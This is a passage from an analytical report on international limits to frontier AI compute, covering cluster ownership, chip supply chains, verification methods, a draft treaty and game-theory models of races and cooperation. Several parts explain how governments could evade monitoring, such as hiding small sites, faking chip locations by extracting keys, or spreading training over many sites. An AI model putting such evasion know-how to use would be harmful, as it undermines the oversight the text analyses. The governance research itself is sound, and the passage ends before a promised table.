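| Sines, Portugal | Nscale (British) | Microsoft | 32,000 | 470,000 (September 2027) |
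| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42 (Emirati) | OpenAI | 0 | 250,000 (December 2026), 2,000,000 (January 2028) |

The Malaysian site is more than twice as large as any known site in China. Malaysia can regulate the buildings, but the United States largely decides whether more chips arrive. The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Nanos and his co-authors relay reports that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region that even existing orders will not arrive, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

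The American government has more direct control at Batam because it can give orders to Oracle. The November rule also exempts qualifying American-headquartered users from the new country licences, so American companies can keep expanding in Southeast Asia more easily than others.

The site in the United Arab Emirates divides control most evenly. The Emirates host it and have legal authority over G42, the Abu Dhabi company that is to own the chips. OpenAI will decide which models run there, and the US government licenses the chip exports. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommended building data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia under safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the US government could still block further shipments, but it would need Emirati cooperation to switch off the chips already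 there.

This could become the first frontier-scale cluster outside the United States. In the June table, the largest site in January 2028 is a Meta cluster in Louisiana with 3.7 million H100e, so a site of 2 million would just pass the threshold. It would fall below the threshold by mid-2028 if Microsoft's Wisconsin site reached its projected 4.5 million.

Europe hosts much less compute. The site at Sines, Portugal, had 32,000 H100e in April, about 2% of what Colossus 2 holds now. If it grows as planned, the chips will be in Portugal, their owner will be subject to British law, and an American company will use them.

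### The states that supply the parts

Several states with few large clusters could still stop others from building them. Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which supplies TSMC with chipmaking machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply an AI processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. Japanese companies supply chipmaking machines and materials. If Taiwan or South Korea cut off supplies, fewer new AI chips would be available within months. A Dutch cutoff would take much longer to have an effect, because the machines ASML has already sold would keep working.

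The United States designs most of the chips and applies its export rules to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. The November rule, for example, made it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for designers that Washington has not approved. In practice the supplier states share the third kind of power with the United States, although none of them has to accept an American limit on its own customers.

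High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shows how much this power can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand, but it expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte by then. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but still produce only about a ninth as much compute. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) likewise predicts that export controls will keep Huawei from catching up by 2030.

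The US could also lose much of this advantage by allowing chip sales to China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, calculated that selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so those sales would have roughly quadrupled the total compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

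### Why a large compute lead gives a small lead in models

The estimated American lead in model quality is much smaller than the gap in compute might suggest. The AI Futures Project puts it at three to six months, and Wang at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it may reach nine months as restrictions tighten.

Part of the explanation is that countries do not train models. Companies do, and both countries divide their chips among many of them. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, even though the national ratio is 9 to 1. More compute also speeds up research less than proportionately, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast,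 which is close to what a square-root rule would give:

√3.5 ≈ 1.9

A single training run also needs only a small part of a country's compute. Under the assumptions used earlier for an H100 cluster, the VNET campus could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 24 days, or longer if Huawei's chips spend more time idle. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls therefore affect a whole AI industry more than they affect individual training runs. A shortage of chips limits how many experiments a country's developers can run at once and how many customers they can serve, and neither limit appears in a comparison of the two countries' best models.

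Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves them much of the work of finding out how to get good answers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips with keeping Chinese models close behind, and describes American moves in November against all three. If he is right, the gap in model quality should widen over the next year. If it does not, Chinese developers are probably relying more on their own research than he assumes.

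### Whether American law could replace a treaty

All the frontier-scale clusters and all five leading developers are under American jurisdiction, so Congress could in principle limit frontier training without negotiating with another state. A statute would bind even unwilling companies and remove the antitrust problem. Inspectors could demand records and enter buildings without a foreign government's consent. The law would directly cover the hyperscalers and SpaceXAI, which own almost three quarters of the world's AI compute, as well as smaller American cloud companies. If it applied to owners wherever their clusters were, these companies could not escape it by moving their clusters abroad. A treaty with China would add the 5% of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, plus whatever they had smuggled.

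This argument is strong on who could be made to comply but weaker on whether the limit would last, because a later Congress could repeal it without breaking a promise to anyone. The reporting rules in Executive Order 14110 lasted about fifteen months.

The main objection is that limiting only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. A simple calculation gives a sense of how quickly. Suppose Chinese developers need L months to reach today's American level, and a limit slows American progress to a fraction s of the Chinese pace. Then

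months until the lead disappears = L ÷ (1 − s)

If American developers were nine months ahead, a complete halt would use up their lead in nine months, and progress at half the Chinese pace would use it up in eighteen. A three-month lead would last three months under a halt and six at half pace. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep their present pace, but they might slow down without new American models to distil. Theft could end the lead sooner, since anyone who copied a leading model's weights would catch up at once. Parrack thinks American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state.

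He nevertheless argues that the United States can safely slow down alone if the limit applies to research and companies can still run their models for customers. An American laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research using less than a third of its own. If China put half of its one unit of compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. Because this advantage comes from the stock of chips, a cap on training would preserve it, but a cap on building clusters would gradually reduce it.

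Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million H100e, while OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. Adding a million rented chips could have put a Chinese pool ahead of OpenAI. The case for a unilateral American slowdown therefore depends partly on enforcing the export controls.

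Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes this dependence as part of the case for the strictest controls. The argument is that if frontier AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if it also slows China down. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially if Chinese competitors fell behind, has also argued that keeping the lead depends on tighter chip controls and on stopping distillation. Others, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that tighter controls would only speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

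Rhodium Group estimated how the ratio of American to Chinese compute might change under two American policies. If Washington let Chinese firms rent American compute through hyperscalers, the ratio would peak at 7:1 in 2027 and fall to 5:1 or 3:1 by 2030, depending on how quickly Chinese chip production grew. Strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and H200 sales would raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the ratio would be 17:1 if Chinese production grew slowly, but only 5:1 if it grew quickly. If Chinese production does grow quickly, a unilateral American limit on compute could therefore be safer in 2027 than in 2030 under either policy.

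## How a limit's design changes the number of parties

The number of parties to a compute agreement depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the largest sites would affect about six companies in one country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a cap on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would affect dozens of companies in at least four countries. Lower limits are also harder to check, because the hardware for a forbidden run becomes small enough to hide.

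### From FLOP to chips

Rearranging the earlier formula for FLOP gives the number of chips that a developer needs to reach a threshold in a given time:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds)

An H100 running for 90 days at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^24 needs about 320. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the chips for the larger run would cost about $1 billion, and those for the smaller run about $10 million. Many companies, universities and governments could afford $10 million, and more could afford to rent the chips for three months.

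### How many firms and states each rule reaches

| Rule | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Firms affected today | States affected today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with at least half the record capacity | Does not apply | About 6 owners, plus OpenAI and Anthropic as tenants | 1 |
| Training runs above 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | About 5 to 14 developers | Probably 2 |
| Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | 320 | About 40 to 75 developers | At least 4 |

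The count for sites is the most certain, but it rises quickly if the limit is lower. By Epoch AI's estimates, a limit of 100,000 H100e, about 7% of the current record, would also cover CoreWeave, the smaller cloud company Fluidstack, and whoever owns the chips at Nusajaya in Malaysia and at the VNET campus in China. That would make up to ten owners in three countries, and the database misses many sites.

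The counts for training runs are rougher, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from twelve developers, of which seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Only xAI's Grok 3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had passed 10^26 FLOP.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 12 to 38 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If each developer makes 2.75 of them, the average on Epoch AI's list, there would be 4 to 14 developers. Five is a more likely minimum, since even the smallest of the five leading developers had enough compute a year ago to train such a model in under five days. Epoch AI's list had no Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP, but China's VNET campus could now train one in under a month, so an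 agreement without China would leave out a country able to exceed the limit.

Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed the 10^24 threshold by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above 10^25 to grow by about 70% during 2026. If the number above 10^24 has grown at the same pace, it is now about 105 to 210. At 2.75 models per developer, that is roughly 40 to 75 developers. The number could be higher, because smaller developers probably make fewer models each.

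Some proposals use two thresholds. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Such a run needs about 320,000 H100s for 90 days, and few companies other than the six large owners have that many at one site. But both plans would also require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold at least a dozen developers had passed by mid-2025.

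A rule's reach can also depend on company size. California's law on frontier AI applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. It separately defines "large" developers as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a state agency must review these definitions every year, because more models may cross the threshold as computing improves.

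### Have the forecasts held up?

Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to train models they released. Based on past patterns, they allocated about 90% of that training compute to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table shows their median forecasts for the total number of models by the end of each year, with 90% ranges in brackets.

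| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

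Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 was already within the range forecast for 10^25 at the end of that year. The largest runs, however, have grown more slowly than the trend. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 according to Epoch AI. If training compute had kept growing about fivefold a year, the record would have reached roughly 6 × 10^27. No known run had passed 10^27, and a count of zero is at the very bottom of Kumar and Manning's range.

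One reason is that developers found other uses for their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies were spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long runs. Grok 4 used more data in its initial training than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. If this continues, a threshold of 10^26 will cover fewer firms than the forecasters expected.

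The other possible reason is secrecy. Epoch AI had precise estimates for only nine of the 33 models on its list, and called ten of its entries speculative. Some developers may have passed 10^27 without outsiders knowing. Satellite images can show that a company has built a large site, but a limit on training runs needs reporting rules or inspectors just to establish which developers it covers.

### The 2025 draft agreement

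Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards it until researchers knew how to make it safe, possibly for decades. It has limits on training, hardware and research:

- **Training.** No developer could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or further train an existing one with more than 10^23. A run above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list.
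- **Hardware.** Within 120 days, governments would move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into declared, monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private ownership. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.
- **Research.** Governments would restrict work on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. They would interview researchers, follow where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

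The limit on hardware helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit peak take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore complete a run that requires approval, but would be impractically slow for a banned one.

The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The proposal sets the limit below that because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will make future models of the same size more capable.

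The United States and China would form the council that governs the agreement, and each would have a veto. The proposal estimates that an American pause alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The agreement is therefore meant to include nearly every state. Only members could buy AI chips or run large clusters, and states that refused to join would face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

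Under the draft, two states make the decisions, but nearly every state has to comply. Two governments can negotiate more easily than fifty, but they would then have to persuade or force other states to accept limits that those states had little part in writing. Even two could deadlock. The agreement's technical director could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The paper concedes that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggests starting with transparency measures.

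### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into finding hidden chips, tracking new ones, and making sure monitored ones follow the rules. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention had gone to chips already monitored. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop.

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, because a small building with large cooling towers looks unusual. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. Sites that small are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use as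 much power.

Satellites are a reasonable check on a 10^26 FLOP limit but a poor one on a 10^24 FLOP limit. A site with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of its peak, would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP and only three days to reach 10^24. A government could also hide larger sites from them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

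Concentrated ownership makes the search easier, because a few companies' records cover most chips. Epoch AI used public sources to identify the owners of about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e that chipmakers had sold. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. In 90 days, a million H100s could complete a training run six times as large as Grok 4's, though one hidden project is unlikely to hold them all.

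Investigators have found it harder to locate chips than to name their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that had located about 15% of the chips. Epoch AI's database has since grown to cover an estimated 46%. Governments could find more with sales records, police powers and informants.

In a two-party agreement, each government could search its own territory thoroughly, but neither could be sure that the other was searching honestly. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they would rely on short-notice inspections, whistleblower protections and each country's own intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten leave mutual checking to later work.

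### Tracking new chips

Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret sites, because a developer can spread chips over many buildings but cannot easily make them. Having few owners helps at the end, when inspectors check that the chips have arrived, but the method depends mostly on having few manufacturers. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, the members could stop it from making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this step to keep working at lower thresholds, at least until secret factories become practical.

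However, tracking adds states to the agreement. The United States and China would need help from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, the main supplier states. China would also have to let inspectors into its chip factories.

After installation, someone has to check that the chips stay where they are. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and putting up cameras. A less intrusive method is to have each chip answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough for this are two to five years away. They hope engineers could add such protections to existing chips in one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were.

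### Telling training from inference

Since the same chips train models and run them, inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether anyone is breaking a limit on training. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre records what its chips did. Inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether the records are true, then check whether the unexplained chip-hours could add up to a forbidden run. At 40% of peak throughput, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000. At a site with a million H100s, inspectors could rule out the larger run only if less than about three days' work was unexplained, and the smaller run only if less than about 42 minutes' work was.

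Enforcing limits on the connections between chips might require less access to private records. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates to its weights. When a group of chips answers a user, much less data has to leave the group. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, if inspectors had access to the building.

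Another idea is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip that records the chip's activity or controls which other chips it can connect to. Scher and Thiergart thought one version would take less than two years to design and test. Measuring power use alone is less promising, because a determined government could probably disguise training as something else.

These checks are easier when there are few owners, since inspectors would deal with fewer operators and could place permanent staff at the largest sites. Secrecy remains a problem even with only two governments. Inspectors need the code and data to repeat a sample of the work, so they would need a data centre that both countries trust not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Military and intelligence agencies would be even less willing to open their facilities. If the other checks failed, inspectors could have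 the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that reliable, but it would also end the sites' legitimate work.

Existing models could also become a problem. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, its owner can make progress by running it, without a large training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think models were obviously capable enough for this to matter. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement signed now would probably have to monitor inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues considered much harder.

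### Training spread over many sites

Developers can easily avoid a limit on large sites if they can train one model across several small ones. Seven sites with 5,000 H100s each could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. If slow connections halved their efficiency, it would take 13 sites. None of these sites would be large enough for satellites to find reliably. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, could reach the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

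A limit that counts all the chips a company owns or rents works well against companies that obey an agreement's wording but look for loopholes, because they gain nothing by spreading their chips over more buildings. It works best when a few companies own most of the chips. The draft treaty also forbids owners to network exempt clusters, and it restricts research into training across separate clusters.

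These measures work less well against a cheating government, because it would not declare its chips. It would still need about 32,000 H100s from outside the monitored supply to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but only 320 to reach 10^24. Distributed training therefore weakens a low threshold more than a high one.

### Better methods and falling thresholds

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, a threshold would therefore have to fall:

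threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ 3^t

Starting at 10^26, it would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, a level that roughly a dozen developers in four countries had passed by mid-2025, and to 10^24 after a little over four years. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run would drop from 32,000 to 10,000, the limit for satellites, after about 13 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

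Lowering the threshold over time answers the objection about efficiency, but each year it covers more parties and requires closer inspection. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research, which makes the restrictions easier to enforce, but governments would still have to monitor individual scientists.

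The choice of what to limit could also affect how quickly training methods improve, because developers use large amounts of compute to test new ones. A cap on the size of each run would leave them free to use the rest of their chips for these tests, and might even encourage it, whereas a cap on their total compute would slow the tests too.

Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This relative threshold would keep a regulator's workload fairly steady, but it would rise whenever a developer trained a larger model. If an agreement froze the size of the largest run, the threshold would stay fixed too, and better methods would let developers below it catch up. A relative threshold therefore suits a reporting law better than a lasting cap on ability.

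### Duties on cloud owners

A limit on only the five leading developers would miss about half or more of the world's AI compute. One remedy is to make cloud companies responsible for what their customers do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's current law and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, while an earlier California bill that never became law would have covered compute providers too. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

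Adding the five hyperscalers to the five developers makes only eight companies, since Google and Meta are in both groups. Together they own almost three quarters of the world's AI compute. At a threshold of 10^26, the cloud companies would have to examine only the few customers that wanted tens of thousands of chips for months. At 10^24, they would have to watch everyone who rented a few hundred chips.

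The remaining quarter is about five million H100e, enough for more than 150 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Smaller cloud companies, other businesses and Chinese owners hold most of it. China would have to impose the same duties on its own companies. The draft treaty would let customers in countries that had not joined rent chips only under the same monitoring as everyone else. Its authors would also consider cutting those customers off altogether.

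## What game theory says about few and many rivals

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It usually models a failed agreement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. A compute limit has this structure if each developer wants to keep training while its rivals stop, but all prefer a general slowdown to a race.

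### Why small groups find restraint easier

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a benefit reaches everyone in a group, each member would rather let the others pay. A member will pay for it alone only if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the whole cost:

member's share of the benefit > total cost ÷ total benefit to the group

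The benefit must therefore be worth more than five times its cost in a group of five equal members, and more than fifty times its cost in a group of fifty.

Unequal groups are better at providing shared benefits, because the largest member has the most to gain. Suppose the five frontier developers would benefit from shared safety research in proportion to the compute they used in December 2025. OpenAI, with 28%, would fund the research by itself if the total benefit to all five were about 3.5 times the cost, while SpaceXAI, with 10%, would do so only if the benefit were ten times the cost. OpenAI would still buy too little for the group, since it would stop when another dollar of research brought it less than a dollar in benefit.

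Olson called a group "intermediate" if no member gains enough to act alone but everyone would notice if one member stopped contributing. The leading developers probably form such a group. Olson's equations assume that members act independently, so they leave out the bargaining that small groups can do.

One objection is that the condition does not include the number of members. That number matters only if each new member reduces what the others gain. Protection from a disaster isn't divided in this way, because OpenAI would be just as safe if fifty other firms were safe too. Sociologist Pamela Oliver's course page, *Soc 626 Interests and the Problem of Collective Action*, lists a proof that Olson's equations do not depend on group size. The number of AI developers may still matter, because a firm in a crowded industry has a smaller share of future profits to lose in a disaster.

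The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave other reasons why numbers matter. Governments find it harder to identify a common interest and negotiate over it when there are many of them. He contrasted the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to resolve, with the crisis of 1914, which involved many. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or cannot control its own agencies. If each party has a 90% chance of being reliable, independently of the others, the chance that all are reliable is 81% for two, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

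Punishing cheaters also becomes harder as the number of parties grows. Between two parties, retaliation hurts only the one that cheated. If one of ten developers breaks a limit and the other nine respond by racing, they also hurt each other, and the agreement may collapse. Oye thought institutions could reduce this problem by defining violations clearly and punishing only the violator. Cutting off a developer's chips or rented compute would punish only that developer. He also recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating on any one step. Developers could, for example, agree on quarterly limits for installing chips instead of a single ten-year cap.

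Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argued that when parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but can take longer to reach, because a party that expects to live with the terms for years has more reason to hold out for better ones. Delay would harm a compute agreement, since the clusters would keep growing during the talks.

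### How patient the firms must be

Economists have a more exact result for firms that keep prices high. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, studied firms that do this without an explicit agreement, because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. Suppose n equal firms share a total profit of π in each period. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar received next period. A firm that keeps to the high price expects

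π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π ÷ [n(1 − δ)]

A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit, π, once. The price war then leaves it with nothing. Keeping to the high price is therefore worthwhile if

π ÷ [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Each additional firm makes cheating more attractive because a cheating firm can take customers from more rivals and gives up a smaller share of future profits.

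The calculation assumes that rivals respond in the next period. If they take T years to respond, the cheat keeps the whole profit for T years, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 1 − 1/n, where δ is now the annual discount factor. The last column of the table shows the longest delay at which the condition still holds if firms discount the future at 15% a year.

| Equal firms | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period | Longest delay before rivals respond |
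|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 5 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 19 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 9 months |

Some of these assumptions fit AI developers fairly well, since they compete repeatedly and could respond to a breach by going back to full speed. But the developers' shares are unequal. A firm with a share s of the profits needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep cooperating, so the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat. If profits followed the December 2025 compute shares, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, would need a discount factor of at least 0.9, and the five would find it as hard to cooperate as ten equal firms.

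A small firm can take the whole market only if it has the capacity to serve it. When capacity is limited, the largest firm has the most to gain from cheating, and its rivals may be too small to punish it. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a simple two-firm case in which the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation equals the larger firm's share of total capacity. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, which would put that minimum at 0.9, compared with 0.5 for two equal firms. Unequal compute therefore makes cooperation harder with or without capacity limits, although the limits change which party is likely to cheat.

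The basic result also assumes that no new firms can enter. If there is a 50% chance in each future period that an outsider will arrive and compete the profits away, two firms need a discount factor of 0.67, the same as three firms with no threat of entry. The threat of entry is a serious problem for an agreement among the five developers alone, because such an agreement would leave about half or more of the world's AI compute uncovered.

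Whether an agreement lasts also depends on what the firms agree to limit. A firm can reverse a price cut more easily than it can undo a new building full of chips. Ivaldi and colleagues cite work showing that firms cannot collude on capacity at all if demand is flat and capacity never wears out, because rivals can only adapt to what a cheat has built. Retaliation becomes possible again if demand grows or equipment ages quickly, since every firm has to keep building. AI clusters fit that description, as the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months. Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research "very unlikely", because firms cannot easily observe each other's projects and the results are slow and uncertain. By this reasoning, developers would find a limit on clusters easier to sustain than a limit on research.

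Regulators seem to expect successful collusion only in very small groups. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) studied the European Commission's merger decisions and found that it expected tacit collusion mostly in markets with two firms of similar size. This is evidence of what regulators believed about firms that do not negotiate openly. AI developers with government approval could sign contracts and hire inspectors, so their agreement might be able to include more parties.

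### The smallest coalition that gains

Members of a price cartel earn more while it lasts. Developers that accepted a compute limit would spend less on chips but could lose customers, and firms that refused to sign would share the main benefit, a lower risk of disaster. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how many parties in such a situation must restrain themselves before they are better off for doing so, even if no one else joins them.

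Suppose restraint costs each signatory 10 and gives every party, whether it signs or not, a benefit of 3. If k parties sign, each signatory gains

3k − 10

Each signatory would lose 1 in a coalition of three and gain 2 in a coalition of four, so four is the smallest coalition that gains, whether there are five parties in total or fifty. A coalition of four is also fairly stable. If one member left, the other three would be losing and would probably give up too, so the one that left would get nothing. In a coalition of five, each member gains 5 but could get 12 by leaving, provided the other four carried on.

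Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved a related result, that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation under a treaty that no outside authority enforces. Depending on the problem, three countries can be too many or 200 can be few enough. In theory, the threat of endless retaliation could sustain cooperation in a group of any size if the parties are patient enough. Barrett added the condition that the parties must not prefer, as a group, to forgive a cheat and start again.

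The same numbers show why this condition matters. Suppose that after a breach the other parties abandon restraint for one round, while the cheat makes amends by being the only one to restrain itself. Each of the others then gets 3. If they forgave the cheat at once, each would get 3N − 10, where N is the number of parties. With four parties, forgiving would give each only 2, so they would punish the cheat. With five, it would give each 5, so they would rather forgive, and a party that expects forgiveness has little reason to comply. If restraint cost 598 instead of 10, the largest group willing to punish would rise from four parties to 200, but each would gain only 2 from the treaty. Large groups can enforce such a treaty when they have little to gain from it. A punishment that falls mainly on the cheat, such as a chip embargo, could raise the limit on group size because the punishers would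 give up less.

These examples assume that every party's restraint helps equally. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes instead that the risk depends on the most capable model in existence. A coalition then achieves very little if it leaves out one developer close to the frontier, but fifty distant followers can stay outside for a time without doing much harm. The smallest useful coalition is therefore everyone who could reach the frontier while the limit lasts. With Chinese developers three to nine months behind, the five American developers might be enough for a limit of a few months, but not for one of several years.

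### Why a few rivals may race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

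A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The value of μ determines how much a team can gain by neglecting safety. At μ = 2, dropping all precautions can make up for a skill gap of half the full range.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e if the AI is safe, which has probability s, so the expected gain is x × s × e ÷ μ. The team also takes a greater risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs x/n. The two are equal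 when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose s = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to all three assumptions about what teams know, with μ = 2.

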